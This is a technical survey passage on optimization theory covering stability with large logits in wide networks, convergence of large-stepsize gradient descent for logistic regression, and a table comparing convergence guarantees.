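Training can also remain stable with very large logits when the tangent kernel is not constant. Haas and colleagues study networks of large width M, where a learning rate proportional to 1/√M makes the logits grow like √M, but cross-entropy keeps the activations and gradients bounded.

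Their scalings also imply that, over a fixed number of steps, the weights move a Euclidean distance of order 1, compared with a starting norm of order √M. The relative movement is small, as in lazy training, but the hidden features change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, because each layer's update is concentrated in a few directions that line up with the incoming activations. The tangent kernel diverges with width in this regime, and the proofs that treat it as fixed do not apply.

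Haas and colleagues tested the predictions on fully connected networks up to 16,384 units wide and on language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly like 1/√M under cross-entropy as the width M grew. Under square loss, which they tested on the fully connected networks, it fell like 1/M. They also checked whether wide networks tolerate large learning rates because the updates stop lining up with the activations, but in their transformers the alignment hardly depended on width. The theorem explains why training stays stable but doesn't prove that the loss reaches zero.

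### Very large steps

Linear models can train surprisingly fast because the loss has no minimum. If the inputs have length at most 1, classical theory guarantees that the average logistic loss falls at every step only when the step size is below 8. With such step sizes, reaching a loss of ε takes about 1/ε steps.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* that gradient descent on separable data converges for any fixed step size η. The loss may oscillate at first, but for η ≥ n this phase lasts at most of order η/γ² steps, where γ is here the margin of a separating unit vector on the inputs. The phase ends once the loss reaches 1/η. The curvature of the logistic loss is never larger than the loss itself, so a step of size η is then small enough to keep reducing the loss. From then on, the loss falls roughly like 1/(ηt). If η is proportional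 to the total number of steps T, the final loss is about 1/T², ignoring logarithms. On some datasets, any fixed step size that avoids the oscillation leaves a loss of at least order 1/T after T steps.

The guarantee holds only after about 120n/γ² steps, which is 12 million for 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1. Wu and colleagues also extended the method to two-layer networks close to their linear approximation. The required width depends on the step size, and for ordinary step sizes it is polylogarithmic, matching Ji and Telgarsky's result.

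As an example with even larger steps, take two inputs, (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −0.5), both labelled +1, and start the weights at zero with η = 5,300. The weights swing back and forth, classifying one input correctly and then the other, and the average loss reaches about 457 after the third step. After 13 steps, both inputs are classified correctly and the loss is below one in a million. With a larger η, the loss after 13 steps is even smaller.

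This happens because gradient descent turns into the perceptron algorithm, a method from the 1950s that corrects only misclassified examples. When η is huge, the slope of the loss is almost exactly 1 in size on misclassified examples and 0 on the rest, so the weights divided by η follow almost the same updates as the perceptron. The perceptron finds a separating vector after finitely many steps. The actual weights are η times as long, so the loss is exponentially small in η. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (Musat and Boumal, 2026) proves this for any number of classes. For a fixed dataset, gradient descent reaches any target loss in at most 4n/γ² + 1 steps if η is large enough for that dataset and target, where γ is now the multiclass margin.

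Without that freedom to adapt η to the dataset, the number of steps can depend on η. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, proved that in two dimensions the length of the oscillating phase has a bound that doesn't depend on η, and conjectured the same for higher dimensions. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, disproved the conjecture. For n examples in d dimensions, with a fixed small margin, the worst-case length is of order

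(log η)^min(n−2, d−2)

There is no contradiction with the result of Musat and Boumal, because here the worst dataset can change with η.

Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, independently proved that gradient descent with step size η = 1/ε reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps that grows like a power of log(1/ε). Their exponent is explicit but large. For data that span four dimensions with a margin of 0.5, it is 17, compared with 2 in the bound of Wen and colleagues. With that exponent, the new bound is smaller than the older 1/√ε bound only for losses below about 10^−76, even ignoring constants.

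A tiny training loss doesn't guarantee a good classifier. In the two-input example, the weights after 13 steps lie 11° from the max-margin direction, and their smallest margin divided by their norm is only about 4% of the best possible. Their norm is about 3,500, but weights in the max-margin direction would reach the same loss with a norm of 138. Wu and colleagues could not prove a good margin when η grows with the number of steps.

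*Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that increasing the step size on a fixed schedule gives fast convergence without the oscillating phase. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that large steps also speed up convergence when an L2 penalty keeps the optimal weights finite. However, large steps can make gradient descent cycle forever on data that no linear classifier separates.

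### The guarantees compared

In the table, n is the number of examples, M is the width, and γ is the margin as each result defines it.

| Result | What it assumes | What it guarantees | How far the weights move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | Two-layer ReLU network; positive margin γ; width chosen after the target ε | Average loss of at most ε after about 1/ε steps, ignoring logarithms | About log(1/ε)/γ |
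| Chatterji and colleagues | Two-layer smoothed ReLU network; average loss already below 1/n^(1+C); growing steps | Loss falls to zero like 1/t at a fixed width | Without limit, but the norm grows at most like log²(1/ℒ) |
| Plenk and colleagues, penalty | Wide, smooth network; penalty of strength λ on distance from the start | Logits within order (log M)^c/√M of the linear approximation at all times | At most √(2ℒ(w(0))/λ) |
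| Plenk and colleagues, positive targets | Wide, smooth network; every class has a positive target | The same order of closeness, for logits with their average subtracted | Within a fixed radius, which can be very large if some targets are small |
| Haas and colleagues | Fixed number of steps; width going to infinity; learning rate proportional to 1/√M | Bounded activations and gradients while the logits grow like √M | Order 1, but the hidden features still change |
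| Musat and Boumal | Linear model; separable data; step size large enough for the dataset and the target ε | Loss below ε within 4n/γ² + 1 steps | In proportion to the step size |
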